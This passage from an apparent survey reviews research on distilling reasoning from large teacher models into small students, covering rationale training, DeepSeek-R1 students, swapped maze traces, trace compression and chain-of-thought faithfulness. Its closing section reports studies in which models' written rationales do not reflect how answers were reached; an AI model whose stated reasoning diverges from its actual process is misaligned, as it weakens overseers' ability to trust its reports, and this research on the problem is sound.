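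Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, found the same loss on two other tasks, programming in Rust and summarising text. After answer-only training on either task, OpenThinker 7B stopped writing traces altogether. Qwen R1-D 7B still wrote them for 63.5% of Rust problems but only 0.8% of summaries. Olmo3 7B wrote one every time. The Olmo result does not necessarily contradict Twist and colleagues, because Feng and colleagues counted any non-empty trace, while Olmo's failures in Twist and colleagues' study were mostly traces it started but did not finish.

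Their remedy is to average the parameters of the original model, θ₁, with those of the fine-tuned model, θ₂:

θ = θ₁ + α(θ₂ − θ₁)

They choose the largest α between 0 and 1 at which the merged model still writes a trace for every question in a small calibration set. Summarisation training had cut OpenThinker's average on three unrelated benchmarks from 46.9% to 20.0%, and merging restored it to 45.0%. Merging can also undo some of the gains from fine-tuning. Qwen R1-D's Rust score rose from 30.6% to 50.1% with fine-tuning, then fell to 41.6% after merging.

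The reasoning ability seems to survive further fine-tuning, even when the model's responses no longer show it. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examined models that were trained repeatedly on the same solutions and then fine-tuned again. When a response ended too early, the researchers added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. After answer-only training, this recovered just 6.5% of the extra accuracy that these models had lost compared with models that had seen each solution once. A few updates of training on how to reason restored the reasoning. Some of that training contained almost no mathematics, so it probably revived a skill instead of teaching it again.

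### Small models that learn from a large one

Flan's rationales came from existing datasets. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, obtained new ones from a large teacher model, in three steps:

1. The teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, answers each training question after the instruction "Let's think step by step".
2. The researchers apply answer filtering, as in STaR.
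3. A small student model trains on the remaining rationales and answers.

They also sampled many rationales per question at a temperature of 0.7, which partly offsets the training loss's tendency to favour a single solution. MultiArith has only 420 training questions, but sampling 64 rationales for each gives up to 26,880 before filtering.

The table shows the accuracy of a student with 6.7 billion parameters. Date Understanding is a multiple-choice test about working out dates. The column for several rationales shows results with up to 64 per question on MultiArith and SVAMP and up to 8 on the others.

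| Test | Prompted for steps | Direct fine-tuning | One rationale per question | Several per question | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 5.0% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 78.9% |
| SVAMP | 1.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% | 64.7% |
| Date Understanding | 15.3% | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% | 73.9% |
| GSM8K | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% | – | 40.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0% | 76.2% | 56.8% | – | 61.8% |
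| StrategyQA | 51.1% | 65.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% | 53.6% |

On MultiArith, fine-tuning on rationales more than doubled the score of direct fine-tuning, and sampling more rationales per question added another 20 points. On SVAMP, fine-tuning on one rationale per question scored below direct fine-tuning, but using more rationales per question scored above it. The student scored poorly on GSM8K with or without rationales.

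Rationales clearly hurt performance on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, where direct fine-tuning beat even the teacher. Ho and colleagues read the student's mistakes on CommonsenseQA and found that many included a reasonable argument for a different choice. The official answer was often a matter of opinion. A model can learn such preferences from thousands of labels, but deriving them by reasoning is hard. STaR beat direct fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA with a model of similar size, but direct fine-tuning reached only 60.0% in that experiment.

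Some of the improvement on MultiArith came from question patterns the model had seen in training. Many of the dataset's problems share a template, with only the names and numbers changed. When Ho and colleagues put all the problems from each template in either the training set or the test set, accuracy with one rationale per question fell from 34.4% to 21.4%, still well above the prompted score.

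They also checked the reasoning behind answers that had passed the filter. Of the teacher's 170 correct answers to Date Understanding training questions, 27.6% rested on faulty or misleading steps. Removing these by hand left 123 examples, and the student's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.0%. With 123 examples chosen at random from the 170, it scored 50.5%. Sound reasoning helped when the number of examples was equal, but having more examples helped at least as much. The test has only 111 questions, so 55.0% is six answers below 60.4% and five above 50.5%. A 1.3-billion-parameter student showed a wider gap, scoring 28.8% with the sound examples and 18.9% with the random ones.

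### A larger student and a calculator

In December 2022, Magister and colleagues used the same basic method with larger students and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM as the teacher. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 8.11% on GSM8K with direct fine-tuning and 21.99% when fine-tuned on PaLM's rationales. A 220-million-parameter T5 model trained on rationales matched the larger model's score from direct fine-tuning.

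The student often set up a problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. When a calculator recomputed each equation in its rationale and carried the corrected result forward, the student's accuracy rose to 38.21%. The same calculator raised PaLM's accuracy only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

PaLM's rationales were also slightly better training data than GSM8K's own human-written solutions, even though there were fewer rationales (5,337 against 6,725) because the filter had removed PaLM's failures. The human-written solutions gave 19.94%, or 26.99% with the calculator. Quantity still mattered, since training on a random fifth of PaLM's rationales gave only 11.22%.

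For StrategyQA, the paper's text contradicts its table. According to the text, the method raised the score from 68.12% to 71.98% with 1,319 training examples. In the table, 71.98% is the score with the dataset's 1,648 human-written rationales. The 1,319 rationales from PaLM gave 67.15%, below direct fine-tuning, and those from GPT-3 gave 63.77%. The test set had only about 200 questions, so PaLM's rationales and direct fine-tuning differed by about two answers. The table gives no evidence that the teacher's rationales helped. Magister and colleagues suggest that small models lack the facts that StrategyQA requires, which would fit Ho and colleagues' poor result on the same benchmark.

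Rationales also had an uneven effect on problems longer than those in training. After learning to track a coin through two flips, the student tracked three flips with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 13.1% for direct fine-tuning. With four flips it scored 70.5%, slightly below direct fine-tuning at 73.8%. Neither method enabled a student trained on two words to join the last letters of three.

### Showing the teacher the answer

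Magister and colleagues changed the prompt to give PaLM the correct answer before it wrote its rationale. This raised the share of GSM8K rationales that reached the right result, and so were usable for training, from 59.98% to 79.37%. When they compared a sample of rationales, they found that most of the benefit came from repairs to a single wrong or missing step, rather than from PaLM copying the answer onto the same faulty reasoning.

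Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, where one model served as both teacher and student. The task was to choose the right call to a software tool. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the examples unaided and 100% when the prompt included a demonstration of the correct response. The model could get a perfect score by copying the demonstration, but the researchers read 50 of its rationales and judged the reasoning valid in all of them.

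*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested whether a teacher given the correct answer derives it or only justifies it. The researchers replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a random wrong one, and the teacher ended with that wrong answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. Like Peng and colleagues, they object to training a student on such reasoning. They expect the problem to be worst in mathematics, where a bare number doesn't show how to reach it. However, a teacher that justifies wrong answers can still write sound rationales for correct ones, as PaLM's repaired steps suggest.

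## 2023 to 2026: what a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning

The student models of 2022 generated a rationale before every answer. Their gains could have come from generating these steps at test time, or from changes that training on such steps had made to their parameters. Later researchers separated the two by having student models answer without generating any steps, and by training them on scrambled, swapped or cut rationales.

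### Rationales as a second task

In May 2023 Hsieh and colleagues introduced a method they called distilling step-by-step. The teacher, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, writes a rationale for each training question after seeing about ten worked examples. The student then trains on two tasks. When the input starts with the prefix "[label]", the target is the answer. When it starts with "[rationale]", the target is the rationale. The loss is

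L = L_label + λ L_rationale

where L_label is the average loss on the answers, L_rationale is the average loss on the rationales, and λ sets how much the rationales count. At test time the input carries the "[label]" prefix and the student answers at once, so the rationales can help only by changing the parameters that both tasks share.

One example question is how much more carpet Jesse needs for an 11-by-15-foot room if she already has 16 square feet. The rationale includes the rule that area is length times width. A student model trained only on questions and answers might need many examples to learn this rule.

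The table gives the accuracy of a T5 student with 220 million parameters.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 88.38% | 43.58% | 62.19% | 62.63% |
| Rationale and answer as one text | 88.88% | 43.50% | 61.37% | 63.00% |
| Two tasks, 20-billion-parameter teacher | 89.12% | 48.15% | 63.25% | 63.00% |
| Two tasks, PaLM as teacher | 89.51% | 49.58% | 63.29% | 65.50% |

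Training on the rationale and answer as one text, as Ho and colleagues and Magister and colleagues had done, barely changed accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Training on them as separate tasks raised accuracy on all four tests, although only the gain on ANLI was large. The student also beat direct fine-tuning on the full dataset with only an eighth of the examples on e-SNLI, a quarter on ANLI and three quarters on CommonsenseQA.

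In the paper's headline result, a 770-million-parameter T5 beat few-shot PaLM on ANLI using 80% of the training data, while the same T5 struggled to match PaLM when fine-tuned directly on all of it. The student was a specialist trained on most of the ANLI dataset, whereas PaLM was a generalist given only a handful of examples in its prompt. The student also had human labels. When Hsieh and colleagues trained students on PaLM's labels instead, the student needed 11 billion parameters to beat PaLM on ANLI.

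### Answer first, rationale second

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) asked why rationales help student models. They gave a teacher model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral, each question and its correct answer, and had it write a rationale averaging about 36 tokens. They then trained three students of about 2 billion parameters or fewer, placing the rationale either before or after the answer.

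With the answer first, the loss is

−log p(y|x) − log p(r|x, y)

The term −log p(y|x) is the loss of direct fine-tuning, and −log p(r|x, y) trains the student to explain an answer it has already given. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so a rationale that follows the answer cannot influence the answer.

The table shows the GPT-2 student's accuracy on CommonsenseQA. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the words within each training rationale.

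| Training text | Normal order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11% | – |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.20% | 34.56% |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.92% | 69.56% |
| 15 key tokens after the answer | 71.30% | 71.24% |

Rationales worked better after the answer than before it for all three students on all three tests. When they came after the answer, the order of their tokens hardly mattered, and 15 tokens worked as well as the whole rationale. Wadhwa and colleagues chose these tokens by estimating how strongly each one influenced the answer of a model trained with the rationale first. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, the tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Using 15 words that resembled the answer instead gave a score of 63.81%, hardly better than using no rationale. The useful words seem to be those that link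 the question to the answer.

When the rationale came before the answer, its word order did matter, because the student had to write the rationale before answering, and a student trained on scrambled text wrote scrambled text. Replacing the rationale with up to about 11 meaningless tokens raised accuracy, but never to the level reached with real rationales, so extra computation before the answer explains only part of the benefit.

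The result can be reconciled with the finding by Wei and colleagues that a rationale after the answer did not help a prompted model. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged, while fine-tuning lets the student learn from the explanation even if it never writes one again. The e-SNLI network of Camburu and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because it also trained on explanations after the label and gained no accuracy. But it had over half a million examples, which may have left little for the explanations to add. Hsieh and colleagues gained only about a point on the same data.

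These experiments don't show what happens on long math problems. All three tests were multiple choice, where a student model can often pick the right option by association. The rationales were also barely reasoning in the usual sense. The example printed in the paper begins "The answer is B because", so even the rationale-first student states its choice before giving a reason.

A long calculation is different because later steps need the results of earlier ones. In *Show Your Work*, for example, scratchpad training did not improve a model's direct answers to sums. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything but numbers and symbols from the rationales had little effect on tasks such as multiplication, so the model needed the intermediate results but little of the wording around them.

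Competition problems give more direct evidence. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 problems. The model averaged 31.81% on four mathematics tests before this training, 25.45% after training on the answers alone, and 35.95% after training on a teacher's full reasoning traces.

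### Students of DeepSeek-R1

That teacher was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built it. The team first made R1-Zero by training a large base model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and a set format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives. But its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

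For R1, the team therefore first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. Next they sampled responses from the model, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on these and non-reasoning data, before a final round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1's responses. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports that the model card for the 7-billion-parameter student lists 800,000 curated training examples. The method is the same as in 2022, but it uses far more rationales, and they are much longer.

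DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The resulting model scored 47% on AIME 2024, while a student model of the same size trained on R1's responses scored 72.6%. Better reinforcement learning closed little of this gap, as *DAPO* (2025) reports 50% from the same base model in half as many training steps.

A student trained on very little data can outperform models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student trained on only 920 examples from R1 scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. The best of three models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 50.6%, after training on 17,000 problems. The 920 problems included some from earlier AIME contests, which may have helped the student.

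Smaller students seem to need more examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on s1K, a curated set of 1,000 reasoning traces. At 1.5 billion parameters, the s1K student solved 42.6% of MATH problems and DeepSeek's solved 81.8%. At 32 billion, the scores were much closer (87.0% and 91.4%). On the harder AIME problems, the s1K students were far behind at every size. The two groups started from different versions of Qwen, so they differ in more than the amount of training data.

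Distillation does not always beat reinforcement learning. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 79.5% on AIME 2024, while a newer distilled model of the same size scored 75.8%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same questions, with a teacher of at most 14 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning usually beat distillation, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so differences in teacher strength probably explain some of the disagreement.

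### Traces that belong to another problem

If student models learn to reason by imitating traces, training them on traces for the wrong problems should not help. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the squares with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each trace records every square the algorithm adds to its list of candidates and every square it finishes exploring.

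They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. One group trained on each maze with its own trace and the correct path. Another trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but each trace came from a different maze. The table shows how many new mazes of the same type the models solved.

| Traces in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes that may have loops |
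|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet did at least as well as the others. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. They also fine-tuned an already trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data and got broadly similar results.

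It is unclear what the swapped traces do for the model. They have the right format and contain general information about mazes, and the model still writes a long text before answering. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one token to the next, and that reading them as English is a poor way to understand this role. On that view, a trace could fail as an A\* search and still hold something the model uses. The maze experiment neither confirms nor excludes this.

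The contrast with the shuffled rationales is easier to explain, because a swapped trace is still orderly text that a model can learn to write, and words in random order have no pattern to learn. The maze result may not extend to mathematics in ordinary language. Ho and colleagues, for instance, got somewhat better students from sound rationales than from an equal number of unchecked ones.

### Shortened and truncated traces

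Training on long traces takes a lot of compute, and students that imitate them write long responses. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested in *Compress-Distill* whether shorter traces would suffice. Two large teachers each wrote about 283,000 traces that passed answer filtering. Other models then shortened these traces to 9% to 21% of their original length, keeping the essential steps.

Students trained on full traces were the most accurate in every comparison. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 86.6% overall with full traces from the larger teacher, and 83.4% or 81.7% with compressed ones, depending on which model compressed them. Compressed traces made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. All students saw each example once, so those with full traces also trained on several times as many tokens.

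Griot and colleagues also truncated full traces to the length of the compressed ones. Truncation was clearly worse than compression for the smaller students and about equal for some larger ones. Training on answers alone was worse still. With a method that updates only a small set of added parameters, the 9-billion-parameter student reached 78.1% when trained on answers alone and 86.2% when trained on full traces.

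Removing less of each trace can be harmless. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) deleted the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens, and left the rest as the teacher wrote it. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, MATH and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Student | Full trace | Start and end | Start only | End only |
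|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.51% | 75.19% | 73.67% | 71.83% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 65.78% | 67.50% | 62.16% | 59.86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.97% | 60.04% | 58.16% | 52.68% |

The gains from removing the middle of the traces are only one or two points, and AIME has only 30 problems, so it is safer to conclude only that the middle was dispensable. Hwang and colleagues found that models pay little attention to it when they write the final answer, and that it often consists of repeated checks and detours. Deleting random steps instead lowered the largest student's average to 70.92%. Having another model compress the traces lowered it to 60.08%, which agrees with Griot and colleagues' finding that rewriting hurts performance.

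Liu and colleagues use a binary search to find the shortest opening of R1's trace that the student judges sufficient to solve the problem. The student then writes the rest, and only completions with the correct answer enter the training set. This resembles STaR's rationalization, but the hint is the start of a solution instead of the final answer. Training on the resulting traces raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 39.64%, compared with 35.95% for full traces.

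Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, shortened the trace in a different place. Their teacher and student start as copies of the same model. The teacher writes a full trace r and answers. The student sees only a random opening of it, r̄, and trains to give the same answer by minimising

D( p(y|x, r) ‖ p(y|x, r̄) )

where D again measures the difference between two distributions. The loss covers only the answer, so the student never trains on writing the trace.

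After training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K rose from 26.31% to 63.53% with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens, but fell slightly, from 94.54% to 93.63%, with 8,192. On Dolci, a harder set of mathematics problems, its full-length score dropped from 34.21% to 24.16%. The model had learned to solve easy problems without much of its written reasoning but still needed the steps for hard ones.

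### Faithfulness and inherited habits

An accurate student may still write rationales that do not reflect how it reached its answers. A rationale written after the answer cannot have affected it. When the rationale comes first, researchers have to test whether it affected the answer.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju did this in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by changing a model's rationale partway through and asking for the answer again. They made three kinds of change:

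- They cut the rationale off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps. If the answer stayed the same, the missing steps probably had no influence on it.
- They replaced the remaining steps with filler such as "(...)", which tests the same thing while keeping some text in place.
- They paraphrased the remaining steps. If this changed the answer, the model was probably relying on particular words and not on the argument.

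They fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of three datasets: MedQA (medical exam questions), a commonsense reading test and GSM8K. They then tested every fine-tuned version on all three datasets and on a second set of medical questions. Faithfulness changed little in the GPT models. In Llama, it generally fell after training on the commonsense test or MedQA. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4's rationales were often the least faithful, since cutting them short seldom changed the answer except on GSM8K.

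These results are mainly evidence about fine-tuning without reasoning steps, because only the GSM8K data included them. The Llama models trained on GSM8K wrote more faithful rationales than those trained on MedQA or the commonsense test. Training on steps may have protected faithfulness, but the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty. Lobo and colleagues note that measures of faithfulness are still at an early stage. An unchanged answer could also mean that the question was easy or that the last steps only confirmed a result, not that the rationale was unfaithful.

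Some training methods that make reasoning more efficient should lower these faithfulness scores. Silvestri and Cetin reward a student for giving the same answer from part of a trace as from all of it, which the cutting test counts as unfaithful. They did not run the test, but their students' answers must depend less on the later steps.

Reinforcement learning on correct answers does not necessarily make a model's traces more valid either. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with loops. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A reader who checked the final model's steps would therefore find errors behind most of its correct answers. These traces are not necessarily unfaithful, since a model could follow an invalid trace faithfully.

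Students also take on their teacher's habits. In experiments by Griot and colleagues, students trained on full traces kept reasoning until they hit the 8,192-token limit in up to 15.4% of responses. With compressed traces, the 8- and 9-billion-parameter students did this in at most 1% of responses. Kim and colleagues found that training on correct but overconfident solutions made a reasoning model worse, which suggests that the style of the training text can matter more than its correctness. Hsieh and colleagues warn that a student can also inherit its teacher's social biases, although their experiments measured only accuracy.
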